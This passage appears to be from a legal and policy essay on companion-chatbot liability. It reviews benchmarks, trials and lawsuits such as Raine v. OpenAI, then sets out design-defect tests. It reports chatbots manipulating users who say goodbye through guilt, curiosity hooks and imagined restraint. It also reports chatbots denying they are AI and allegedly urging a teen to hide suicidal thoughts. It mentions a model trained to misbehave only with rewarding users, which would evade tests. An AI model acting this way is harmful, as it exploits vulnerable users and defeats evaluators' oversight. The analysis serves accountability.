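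Anthropic's two models averaged 0.14 and 0.26, OpenAI's 0.39 and 0.40, Google's 0.80 and 0.82, and xAI's 0.82 and 0.99. One Grok model told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available and asking around would take longer. Scores from a second judge model put the eight models in nearly the same order but with much smaller gaps, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. The test covers only how chatbots respond to users who seek a relationship, not relational behaviour the chatbots start themselves.

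For EUDAIMONIA, Huang and colleagues used messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, about a third of them word for word and the rest rewritten. They checked chatbots' replies against nine rules. A chatbot breaks a rule if, for example, it claims to have a body or a home, flatters the user unprompted, or fails to say that it is an AI when the user seems to think it is a person. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 27% of checks, the Claude Opus models in about 30%, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models in around 60%. The researchers kept only checks that at least one older model had failed, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

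Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested ten models with simulated users, who push harder than most real users would. Across 12 undesirable behaviours linked to emotional dependence, the models avoided the behaviour in only 35% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 60%.

All these tests mark chatbots down for getting too close. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) built *CompanionBench* to test whether a chatbot is good company, and in particular whether it gives real support or only sounds warm. They trained a simulator on real users' messages and gave it 500 characters to play, in matched Chinese and English versions. Each character has things to reveal at three depths, and reveals the deeper ones only if the chatbot shows real understanding. Characters withdraw if the chatbot lectures, judges or hurries them.

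In one of their examples, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. She closes up when a reply calls her "sweetheart" and promises that the couple will be happy. A plainer reply, which recognises that she sees marriage as giving up her own say, gets her to talk about losing control of her life.

Each conversation lasts 20 turns. Models from three companies then act as judges and rate ten abilities, including tolerating uncertainty and challenging the user when necessary. A separate measure tracks how much the character revealed. Of 28 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 scored highest in English, between 8.2 and 8.3 out of 10. GPT-4o came second to last with 5.8, and all three models built for role-play finished in the bottom five. The most common failing was warmth without substance, such as empty encouragement, and no model got characters to reveal their deepest concerns.

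If this is right, a chatbot's affectionate manner is poor evidence that it is helping anyone. But the simulated users withdraw from empty warmth partly because the researchers designed them to, so the ranking can't show that real users would. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the models with human counsellors, and they warn that a high score doesn't mean a chatbot is safe.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

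De Freitas and colleagues measured only how often companion apps, in the form people use them, respond manipulatively to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o chat with six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers then read every reply to the goodbye for signs of manipulation. They found such signs in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish. The overall rate of 37% excludes Flourish; including it would lower the rate to 31%.

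The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also implied that they would be hurt if the user left, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the character described restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

These are rates per goodbye, and most conversations don't include one. In three sets of real conversations the researchers examined, users said goodbye 12% to 23% of the time. If PolyBuzz's users say goodbye as often, they would get one of these replies in roughly 7% to 14% of conversations. The researchers collected the replies by May 2025, and the apps may have changed since, although De Freitas's April 2026 summary still gives the figure as over one-third.

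An experiment with 1,161 adults also tested whether the tactics work. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. After a neutral reply, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. After the curiosity tactic ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other tactics also kept people longer than a neutral reply, but had smaller effects. Participants stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. A second experiment found that the curiosity tactic worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

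An extra minute and a half of chat isn't harmful in itself, and the experiment didn't follow anyone long enough to detect dependence. But a further experiment suggests that companies can't rely on complaints to find manipulative tactics. People who read the clingier replies were more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The curiosity hook had kept users chatting longest, and people who read it rated it as manipulative, but they were no more inclined to quit or warn others than people who read a neutral goodbye.

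### The case for judging by behaviour

Outsiders can measure a chatbot's behaviour without the company's permission. De Freitas and colleagues needed little more than accounts on the apps, and Singh and colleagues published their prompts, transcripts and code so that anyone can repeat the test.

A company or regulator can also test a model's behaviour before release by running thousands of simulated conversations. Under a standard based on outcomes, they could act only after someone had been hurt.

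A final reason to judge models by their behaviour is that companies control it, at least well enough to be held to a limit. Singh and colleagues found that models from the same company scored alike whatever their size, while scores differed widely between companies, which suggests that training choices matter most. xAI's failure rate on EUDAIMONIA fell from 67% to 14% between Grok-3 and Grok-4.7, and OpenAI has published its own before-and-after figures on emotional reliance.

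Control is not perfect, however. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53% of the checks on whether it tells users it is an AI when they seem to think it is human, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 59%. Every company would exceed a limit of zero failures, so that limit would not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A fairer limit would start from the failure rates of the best comparable products and become stricter as those products improve.

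Companies that improve their models' scores may also draw complaints from users. According to Kaffee and colleagues, GPT-5-mini keeps firmer boundaries than o4-mini, and users complain that it is "colder". The two models have almost the same average on the leaderboard, so the change may have achieved less than OpenAI hoped.

### Which behaviours are wrong

The same sentence can help one user and hurt another. "You'll be okay" is a kind thing to say to someone waiting for exam results. But *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked "will I be okay?" and similar questions over some 50 to 200 exchanges, and kept asking after they had an answer. Reassuring them again may strengthen the habit of asking. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that no single sign of overreliance in real companion chats was consistently linked to harm, and that much depended on whether the user was also distressed,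 deferential or short of other support.

One reply is to include context in the definition, for example by counting reassurance only after the user has asked the same thing many times. In Singh and colleagues' scoring guide, ordinary sympathy for a distressed user is neutral, and only replies that encourage dependence score high. This works when the context is in the conversation, but a user who has stopped seeing friends may not mention it. Some limits will therefore block replies that would have helped, just as speed limits slow down drivers who would have been safe. That is acceptable if the behaviour does more harm than good overall, which can only be established with evidence about users.

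Researchers also disagree about which behaviours to count. Huang and colleagues count unprompted compliments and any expression of emotion as violations, while Liu and colleagues give models credit for sharing a user's excitement at good news. Kaffee and colleagues mark a model down for follow-up questions that prolong a chat, but in CompanionBench the model's goal is to get the user to open up. In Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' test, models avoided inviting further conversation only 1.7% of the time, which may well mean that the test counts ordinary politeness as a failure.

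People who apply the same definition disagree too. Pairs of outside experts who judged the same ImpactBench conversations agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the behaviour. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked parents whether replies to prompts about child-safety risks were acceptable, and a second parent agreed with the first in 78% of cases. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) warns that secrecy, exclusivity and rapid intimacy, which its benchmark treats as manipulative, may be normal or even protective in some cultures.

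Defenders of this standard can answer that the other two standards have the same problem. Judging intent requires deciding which aims are wrong, and judging outcomes requires deciding what counts as harm. A list of behaviours is at least public, so companies can read it in advance.

The disagreement is also smaller for some behaviours than for others. Most people would think badly of a man who told a lonely teenager to keep their friendship secret from her parents, ran down her other friends, or made her feel guilty whenever she had to go. Even without knowing whether she was harmed, they would object because he is isolating or pressuring her. The same goes for a chatbot that denies being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. But pet names, compliments and a warm tone are wrong only if they tend to harm users, so the case for limiting them depends on evidence about outcomes.

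Claims of feeling are harder to judge. A user who knows that Replika is software isn't deceived when it says it will miss them, and may enjoy the line as fiction. But knowing this doesn't remove the pressure of a plea to stay. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI, yet 43% of those who kept talking after a manipulative goodbye answered politely, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". Pleas to stay are therefore a stronger candidate for a limit than the occasional "I missed you".

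### Requested personas and training to the test

Many users choose a clingy character or write one themselves, and it may seem unfair to blame the company for giving them what they asked for. Huang and colleagues deal with this by treating their rules as defaults that an informed adult can override, for example by explicitly asking for role-play. A tester would then measure the model once without such a request and once with it, and apply a looser limit the second time.

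That answer works less well for apps that host characters written by other people. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random, so some of the manipulation may come from what the characters' creators wrote. Still, Character.AI's rate of manipulation was less than half that of the other two. Either its model handles such characters differently or the company promotes different ones, and the company influences both. A user who asks for a jealous girlfriend has agreed to a story, but when they say they have to log off, they are no longer speaking as part of it, and the company could train its model to recognise that.

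Another worry is that companies will train their models to pass a published test and change nothing else. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but withheld 229 longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, released that September, had the two lowest failure rates on both sets. So their improvement wasn't limited to the published messages, and if xAI and OpenAI did train for the test, the training also improved the models' behaviour in the unpublished conversations.

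However, the hidden conversations come from the same source and test the same rules, so they would not expose a model that had swapped one tactic for another. A company that trained away guilt appeals might get more curiosity hooks, which kept people in the conversation longer in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The hidden conversations would also miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which misbehaved only with the 2% of users who rewarded it. Testers can add new behaviours and more vulnerable simulated users every year. They will always be somewhat behind, but having to keep up with them at least makes a company work on the right problem.

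### The four cases

In **Case A**, the company passes. It wanted users to become attached, but its chatbot simply says goodbye, so there is no clingy behaviour to count. This result applies only to the current version. If the company keeps trying and a later version starts to cling, that version will fail the next test.

In **Case B**, the verdict is against the company, whether or not anyone there knew. Users harmed before the first complaint had no claim under the intent standard, but they are covered here because the model was already over the limit when they used it. The company could dispute whether saying "I missed you" belongs on the list, but it would have more trouble defending the requests to stay.

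The company wins **Case C** because its model showed little clinging in tests, and the harmed user gets nothing. That verdict depends on whom the tests included. If the model behaves well on average but clings to isolated people in long conversations, and this user was one of them, the relevant measure is how often it clings to people like them, and the verdict could change.

Under this standard, **Case D** goes against the company. Its users report feeling less lonely, but that doesn't offset the chatbot's high rate of clinging. The company could argue that its users are adults who chose a clingy companion, but it built the clinging in for everyone. The argument would help if users had explicitly asked for it. To test whether the clinging is what relieves their loneliness, the company could offer some users an equally friendly version that lets them leave.

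## Judging by what happens to users

If companies are responsible for what happens to users, a company whose chatbot begs users to stay has nothing to answer for when the begging does them no harm. A company is responsible if its chatbot causes a user to become isolated, even if that chatbot is reserved.

### What counts as an outcome

Judging by outcomes means comparing how a user is doing with how they would have done without the chatbot. Isolation is an obvious harm to look for. It can mean spending less time with other people or feeling lonelier, and either can happen without the other.

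Users can also be distressed when access ends. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Its users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Grief doesn't prove that the relationship was bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends. But it creates a problem for regulators, because ordering a company to withdraw a harmful companion would hurt the users most attached to it.

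Self-harm is the most serious outcome, but it is rare and has many causes, so a trial with a few thousand participants can't measure a chatbot's effect on it. Benefits such as relief from loneliness also count.

Dependence is less clearly an injury if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose a man has deleted a companion app three times and reinstalled it within the hour each time, although he still works, sleeps and sees his friends. He has lost some control over his life and minds losing it, which seems like a small injury. Now suppose a woman discusses her feelings only with a chatbot, has never wanted to stop, and is doing well. Her reliance is exclusive, so she meets one of the criteria for dependence, but it is hard to say what she has lost. She may be worse off if the app closes, but American courts generally don't compensate people for a risk of injury alone. It seems best to treat dependence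 as an injury when the user has lost something they value, including control over their own time, and as a warning sign otherwise.

### Effects over a day, a month and a year

The clearest benefits appear soon after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. On four of the seven days, they were significantly less lonely than a control group. Participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. But these measurements came right after the sessions, so the relief may have been brief.

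*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup* (2026) reports a longer-lasting benefit. Researchers randomly assigned people who had been through a breakup either to one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about the breakup, or to questionnaires alone. A week later, the chatbot group was less distressed than the questionnaire group. But the chatbot was built for this task rather than for companionship, and some of the benefit may have come from writing about the breakup.

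The evidence over a month is more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely (by about 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4) and socialised very slightly less (by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5). The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

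Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

The comparisons between assigned versions are better evidence of cause, and they don't show that warmer chatbots are worse. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower for emotional dependence than people with text, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among heavy users, people with the neutral voice socialised less than people with text. Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, which itself depended on the version, so these comparisons are still imperfect evidence of cause. The participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion app, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

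*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on the same trial. People benefited more from an AI's emotional support if they had chosen it, but receiving it changed whom they preferred to confide in even if they hadn't chosen it. Findings from people who seek out a companion may therefore not apply to people who start using one without meaning to.

Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold models, also four weeks long, is the most direct test of relational behaviour. People who used warm versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used cold ones, and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, close to the researchers' estimate of how typical 2025 models behaved.

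Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval extending 0.05 standard deviations either way. This is good evidence that a month of short weekday chats with a warm model does little to the average person's emotional or social health.

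But an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 1% of users got worse by half a standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.005 standard deviations, far too little for this trial to detect. Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked at individuals, and found that 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less, which they treat as a sign of dependence forming. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When warmth was combined with emotional instead of political conversation, one more in every 11 showed it. People who showed the pattern were not necessarily harmed.

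Habitual use doesn't prove dependence either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were found to be more habit-forming than the chats.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for emotional use on a much larger scale. The team, led by OpenAI, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed little sign of emotional use, but a small number showed it in over half of their conversations. Some people's emotional use grew over time, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in their lives caused the increase.

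*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study and has the least reassuring results. It surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between involvement and lower well-being. The pattern also appeared among people who hadn't originally come for companionship.

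The links were weak, though. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later, and through continued use it predicted well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues also measured time with other people only once, in the second survey, so someone who lost touch with their friends and then turned to a chatbot would fit the pattern just as well as someone whose chatbot had replaced their friends. And 63% of participants dropped out, with the heaviest users among the most likely to leave. The study is therefore weak evidence that companions make people unhappy, though it is a good reason to run year-long trials.

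### Reliance and harm in donated chats

Trials measure changes in people but rarely show what happened in the conversations. Nguyen and colleagues read the conversations instead. Of 303 Replika and Character.AI users surveyed by earlier researchers, 167 agreed to donate chats. After removing screenshots and pure role-play, the team had 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

The researchers drew up a taxonomy of relational risks from earlier studies. One part lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. The other lists 35 kinds of harm, from sadness to divorce. Three to five people coded each transcript, and a label counted only if a majority agreed. Coders recorded a harm only if the conversation tied it to the chatbot, so telling the chatbot about an unhappy marriage was not enough.

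Overreliance behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%) and harms in 12 (10.5%). At least 60 transcripts therefore contained signs of overreliance but no visible harm. A regulator that treated every sign of overreliance as an injury would have been wrong about at least five-sixths of the transcripts it flagged.

The most widespread behaviour by far, found in 58 transcripts, was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, as when one user asked to hear about its life as a spy. Behaviours closer to dependence were much rarer, so the 63.2% is not the share of users who were dependent. Users claimed in five transcripts that the chatbot met their needs as nobody else could, and the coders found compulsive returning in only one. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of all messages that showed overreliance.

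Some of the harm came from chatbots that didn't pay enough attention. A man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name. He replied that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. Another user felt guilty for not spending enough time with a companion chatbot, but also credited it with keeping them alive. Weighing the good against the bad in that relationship would be difficult even with the whole transcript.

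The two parts of the taxonomy also overlap. The list of harms includes "dependency", which appears in six transcripts, and the list of overreliance behaviours includes "emotional dependence". Without that overlap, the gap between reliance and harm might be even wider.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available models could find the overreliance behaviours automatically. For 12 of the 14, at least one combination of model and prompt met their standard for accuracy. The models never detected the two rarest behaviours, compulsive returning and saying that one has no need to talk to others.

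The test was easier than monitoring a real app, because one in five of its messages contained the behaviour. Claims that the chatbot is uniquely able to meet the user's needs appeared in 16 of 12,726 user messages. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In the test, about four in five of its flags would be correct. At the natural rate of 16 in 12,726, only about one in 45 would be. A company could use such a detector to choose conversations for closer study, but not to decide who has been harmed.

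The sample limits what these figures can show about users in general. Even if Nguyen and colleagues had picked 114 transcripts at random, the true rate of visible harm could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. The transcripts came from volunteers, and people who had come to serious harm may have been less willing or able to donate their chats. Of the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half donated a history spanning about two and a half hours or less. Harm that builds up over months, or that a user never mentions to the chatbot, would not appear.

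### General and specific causation

A person who sues over harm from a chatbot usually has to show that this kind of chatbot can cause this kind of harm (general causation) and that it caused their own harm (specific causation). Experimental trials mainly help to show general causation.

Kirk and colleagues' trial is evidence that warm models can produce early signs of dependence. But by a rough calculation from their results, about five in six of the people who showed those signs with a warm version would also have shown them with a cold one. If the warm version also discussed emotional matters, the share would be about two in three. Most people with those signs therefore could not show from these numbers alone that warmth was probably responsible.

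American courts have faced this problem with drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law asked whether a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If a drug doubles a risk, half of the cases among people who took it would have happened anyway, so a drug that more than doubles the risk is the more likely cause. A claimant with evidence about their own case, which a chat history can sometimes provide, may not need such a strong statistical link.

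Reverse causation is a particular danger with companion chatbots, because lonely people have more reason to use them. In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness at the start was by far the best predictor of loneliness at the end. Something else can also cause both the loneliness and the use. For example, a man whose marriage ends may see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more.

Under a long-standing rule of American injury law, defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a company can owe full compensation to a user who was already unusually easy to hurt. But it doesn't owe compensation for harm that would have happened without its product.

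Even a single set of conversations can raise separate questions about what they caused. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long use of ChatGPT. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case, doubting that the state case would settle everything. A jury could find that the chatbot reinforced Soelberg's suspicions of his mother without finding that it led to his death.

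### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within months and validated his darkest thoughts. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. They also allege that it gave him information about methods of suicide and urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family.

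OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that trusted people ignored him when he reached out to them, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

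Those earlier thoughts are relevant to whether he would have died anyway, but they don't rule out ChatGPT as a cause. In California, a product can be a legal cause of a death if it was a substantial factor, even if other factors contributed. The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but the Raines describe thousands of chats, and what ChatGPT said in the rest of them matters too. If it told him to get help and also discouraged him from confiding in his family, a jury would have to judge the combined effect.

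The timing is also ambiguous. The Raines say that OpenAI loosened its rules on discussing suicide in February 2025, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. ChatGPT may have drawn him in, he may have turned to it more as his condition worsened, or both. The sycophantic GPT-4o update can't have played a part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

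OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that under the company's terms of service, users may not ask for advice about self-harm and should not rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. Misuse is a stronger defence when a company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI expected some users to bring up suicide, since it tested models on the subject. The Raines also quote a May 2024 instruction to the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users brought up suicide. The terms of service are unlikely to make such conversations unforeseeable, although a jury might still assign Adam some of the responsibility.

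American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the chain of causation. They recognise exceptions, but the Raines will have to overcome that argument.

Even a verdict for the family might not establish that relational behaviour caused the death. The Raines blame both the relationship and the information ChatGPT provided, and a jury could find for them based on the information alone. The case was still at an early stage in August 2026. A San Francisco court had grouped it with other suits over ChatGPT, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge approved the claimants' lead lawyers that month.

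### The argument for judging by outcomes

The strongest reason to judge by outcomes is that injured people get compensated. Someone who has lost their friends, their job or a child needs the same help whether the company was malicious, careless or unlucky. The company can spread the cost across its customers through prices or insurance, which one family can't do.

Making companies pay for harm also gives them a reason to prevent it. Suppose a feature brings in $2 million a year and does $5 million of damage to users' lives. The company will keep the feature unless it has to pay for the damage. Nobody has to list the forbidden behaviours, so a company can't avoid paying by replacing guilt appeals with a tactic that testers haven't thought of. It can still build a very affectionate companion if the companion does people good.

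This works only if the harm leads to claims. If a million people each spend an hour less a week with friends because of a companion chatbot, the total loss is large, but hardly any of them will notice the cause and none will find it worth suing over. A regulator could detect such a loss with a large trial and act on it. Lawsuits will mostly concern rare, severe cases, where cause is also hardest to prove.

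Liability depends on luck, which can seem unfair. Two companies may release equally safe chatbots, and one may happen to attract a user in crisis. Punishing the unlucky company would be hard to justify, but requiring it to pay compensation doesn't imply blame. Luck matters less to a company with hundreds of millions of users, because its rare harms will be fairly predictable. It matters a great deal to a small company, which a single judgment could bankrupt. Insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk, but so far they have little evidence to use.

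Hindsight is a more serious problem. Once a jury knows that someone died, ordinary messages in the transcript can look like warnings. Strict liability partly avoids this, because the jury doesn't have to decide what the company should have foreseen. But hindsight can also distort judgments about cause, by making an affectionate reply seem to have led to the death. One remedy is to show jurors similar conversations with users who came to no harm. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that there would be plenty, though those users' privacy would need protecting.

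The most troubling objection is that companies might stop serving vulnerable people. A lonely or suicidal user brings in no more subscription revenue than anyone else but creates a far greater risk of a lawsuit. A company's simplest response is to end the conversation as soon as such a user mentions distress. The title of *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems who use chatbots for support, suggests that some of these users may have nobody else they are willing to talk to. Turning them away may harm them without ever leading to a lawsuit.

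Supporters of an outcome standard can point out that a company pays only for harm it causes, not for everything its users suffer. Abandoning someone in crisis could in principle count as causing harm, but courts would find that harder to recognise than a damaging reply. The company also gets no credit in a lawsuit for the people it helped. If a chatbot prevents ten suicides and contributes to one, the company may be sued over the one. Liability could then persuade the company to withdraw the chatbot, even though it is a great success judged by all its outcomes.

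Lawmakers could reduce this distortion by capping damages for services that meet a standard of care, or by compensating victims from a fund that all companies pay into. Either measure would weaken each company's incentive to make its own product safer, but would still be better than rules that make refusing to talk to people in distress the safest commercial choice.

### The four cases

Under this standard, the company in Case A owes nothing because nobody was harmed. It is free to keep trying to make users attached until somebody is worse off. A regulator worried about the next version would need a different reason to step in.

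In Case B, the company is responsible for the harm its chatbot caused, even if nobody there knew about the clinging. The injured users still have to prove that the chatbot caused their harm, since dependent users who are doing badly may have been doing badly before they used it. A trial that randomly assigned people to the clinging model or a less clingy one could establish general causation, meaning that the clinging can cause this kind of harm. Each user would then need evidence from their own life that it harmed them.

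The first reading of Case C, which went against the company, holds only if the chatbot caused the user's harm. Good behaviour in tests doesn't rule that out, because a person can become dependent on a polite and reserved chatbot. If the chatbot did cause the harm, the company must pay despite its efforts and the user's unusual vulnerability. This is the harshest result of judging by outcomes, and it is easier to accept if the payment is treated as a business expense rather than a judgement that the company behaved badly.

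Case D no longer clearly favours the company. Most users report feeling less lonely, but how they feel after a pleasant conversation is weak evidence of how they will be doing in a year. If the relief lasts, a regulator considering all users might reasonably leave the companion on the market. A user isolated by the companion's clinging could still sue and win, because other users' relief doesn't undo the harm to that user.

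## When a chatbot's design counts as defective

A user who brings a strict liability claim over a chatbot usually has to prove a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's plan that every copy has and that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

The court judges the product, whatever its maker wanted or knew. Defect law falls between the behaviour and outcome standards because the claimant needs both an injury and something wrong with the chatbot. In Case A nobody has a claim, because nobody was hurt. In Case B the company can lose even though it never wanted the clinging. In Case C the company would have to pay under a pure outcome standard, but here it can argue that its chatbot was well designed and happened to hurt one unusually vulnerable user. In Case D most users' relief may count as a benefit of the design, but a user isolated by the clinging can still sue.

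A defect is harder to prove in some states than in others. Suppose a woman uses a companion app that sends messages begging her to stay whenever she says goodnight. Over a year she sleeps less and less. After the app keeps her talking until 4 a.m. one night, she falls asleep at the wheel on her way to work and breaks her leg.

### What an ordinary user expects

The oldest of the main tests, the consumer-expectation test, comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965. Restatements are summaries of the law that state courts can choose to adopt. Under section 402A, a business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user" is liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the seller took all possible care. According to an official comment, the product must be dangerous "to an extent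 beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer", who has the knowledge common to the community.

The same comment gives whiskey as an example. Good whiskey isn't unreasonably dangerous just because it makes some people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but whiskey contaminated with a poisonous oil is. The app's maker would compare its product to good whiskey, arguing that anyone who downloads an AI boyfriend knows it will act attached to them, and that a few people will overuse it. The woman would answer that the dangers of heavy drinking are common knowledge, but few people know how a year of nightly pleading affects a lonely user.

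Her answer seems better to me than it first looks, because the test is about whether a product is dangerous, not whether it is rude. Chatbots have probably begged regular users of companion apps to stay, since De Freitas and colleagues found manipulation in over a third of replies to goodbyes. Those users may still not know that the begging could make them lose control of their evenings. Participants in the week-long loneliness experiment underestimated how much a chatbot would help them, and users could misjudge harm just as easily.

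Expectations also depend on what the company sold. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a tax return doesn't expect it to plead with them, especially as OpenAI states that ChatGPT isn't designed to replace human relationships. Someone who picks a character labelled as possessive has less reason to be surprised by pleading. The Raines allege that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

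Awkwardly, this test becomes easier for companies to pass as bad behaviour spreads. If every companion chatbot begs and newspapers widely report that begging makes people dependent, ordinary users will eventually expect the danger, and a design that was defective in 2024 might not be in 2030.

### California's second test and the burden of proof

California's Supreme Court addressed part of that problem in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that tipped on sloping ground and injured its operator. The court held that a claimant can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

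1. The product was less safe than "an ordinary consumer would expect", even though the person was using it as the maker intended or in a way the maker could have foreseen.
2. The design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The second is a risk-utility test with the burden of proof reversed. Once the woman has shown that the pleas caused her crash, the company has to justify them. The court said to weigh how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would be. It put the burden on makers because they hold most of the technical evidence.

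In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the first route, the consumer-expectation test. A driver had injured her ankles when a collision pushed a front wheel of her Camaro into the floor. The court reasoned that ordinary people know a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but they don't know how its frame should behave in a particular crash. Jurors may therefore use the test only when they can conclude from users' everyday experience that a design fell below minimum safety. If they would need experts to understand the design, they have to use the risk-benefit test.

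Jurors wouldn't need an expert to tell them that a chatbot shouldn't urge a distressed child to hide things from her parents. Whether a chatbot's pleas at bedtime can make a healthy adult dependent is closer to the question about the Camaro, even though jurors know what clingy people are like. The woman would probably have to use the second route, and may well prefer it.

Under that test, the company must show more than that users feel less lonely. The court weighs the benefits of the challenged feature, here the begging, and users might get the same relief from an equally friendly companion that doesn't beg them to stay. A company that had never tested such a companion would struggle to prove otherwise. Unlike an intent standard, *Barker* gives companies a reason to study their products' effects, but only if they expect good results or expect to lose in court without them.

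### The Restatement Third and Florida's refusal

The American Law Institute's next summary, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), sets a harder test for claimants. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if its foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" and if omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Consumer expectations are one factor in weighing the design, but are no longer enough on their own to establish a defect.

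The woman now has to propose a different design herself, usually through an expert, and the obvious choice is a companion that says goodnight. She must also show that the risk was foreseeable. This resembles a negligence claim, though the court still doesn't ask what anyone at the company actually foresaw. A company that released the first clinging chatbot might avoid liability on that ground, but hardly any company could after several years of published research and lawsuits.

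In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), a construction supervisor sued after working around asbestos dust and developing cancer. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test and refused to make claimants prove a reasonable alternative design. The court thought this requirement put too heavy a burden on injured people and brought back the negligence questions that strict liability was meant to avoid. Either side may still offer evidence about alternative designs. The first major American ruling on a companion chatbot applied Florida law, so the claimant didn't have to show that the chatbot could have been designed more safely.

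### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

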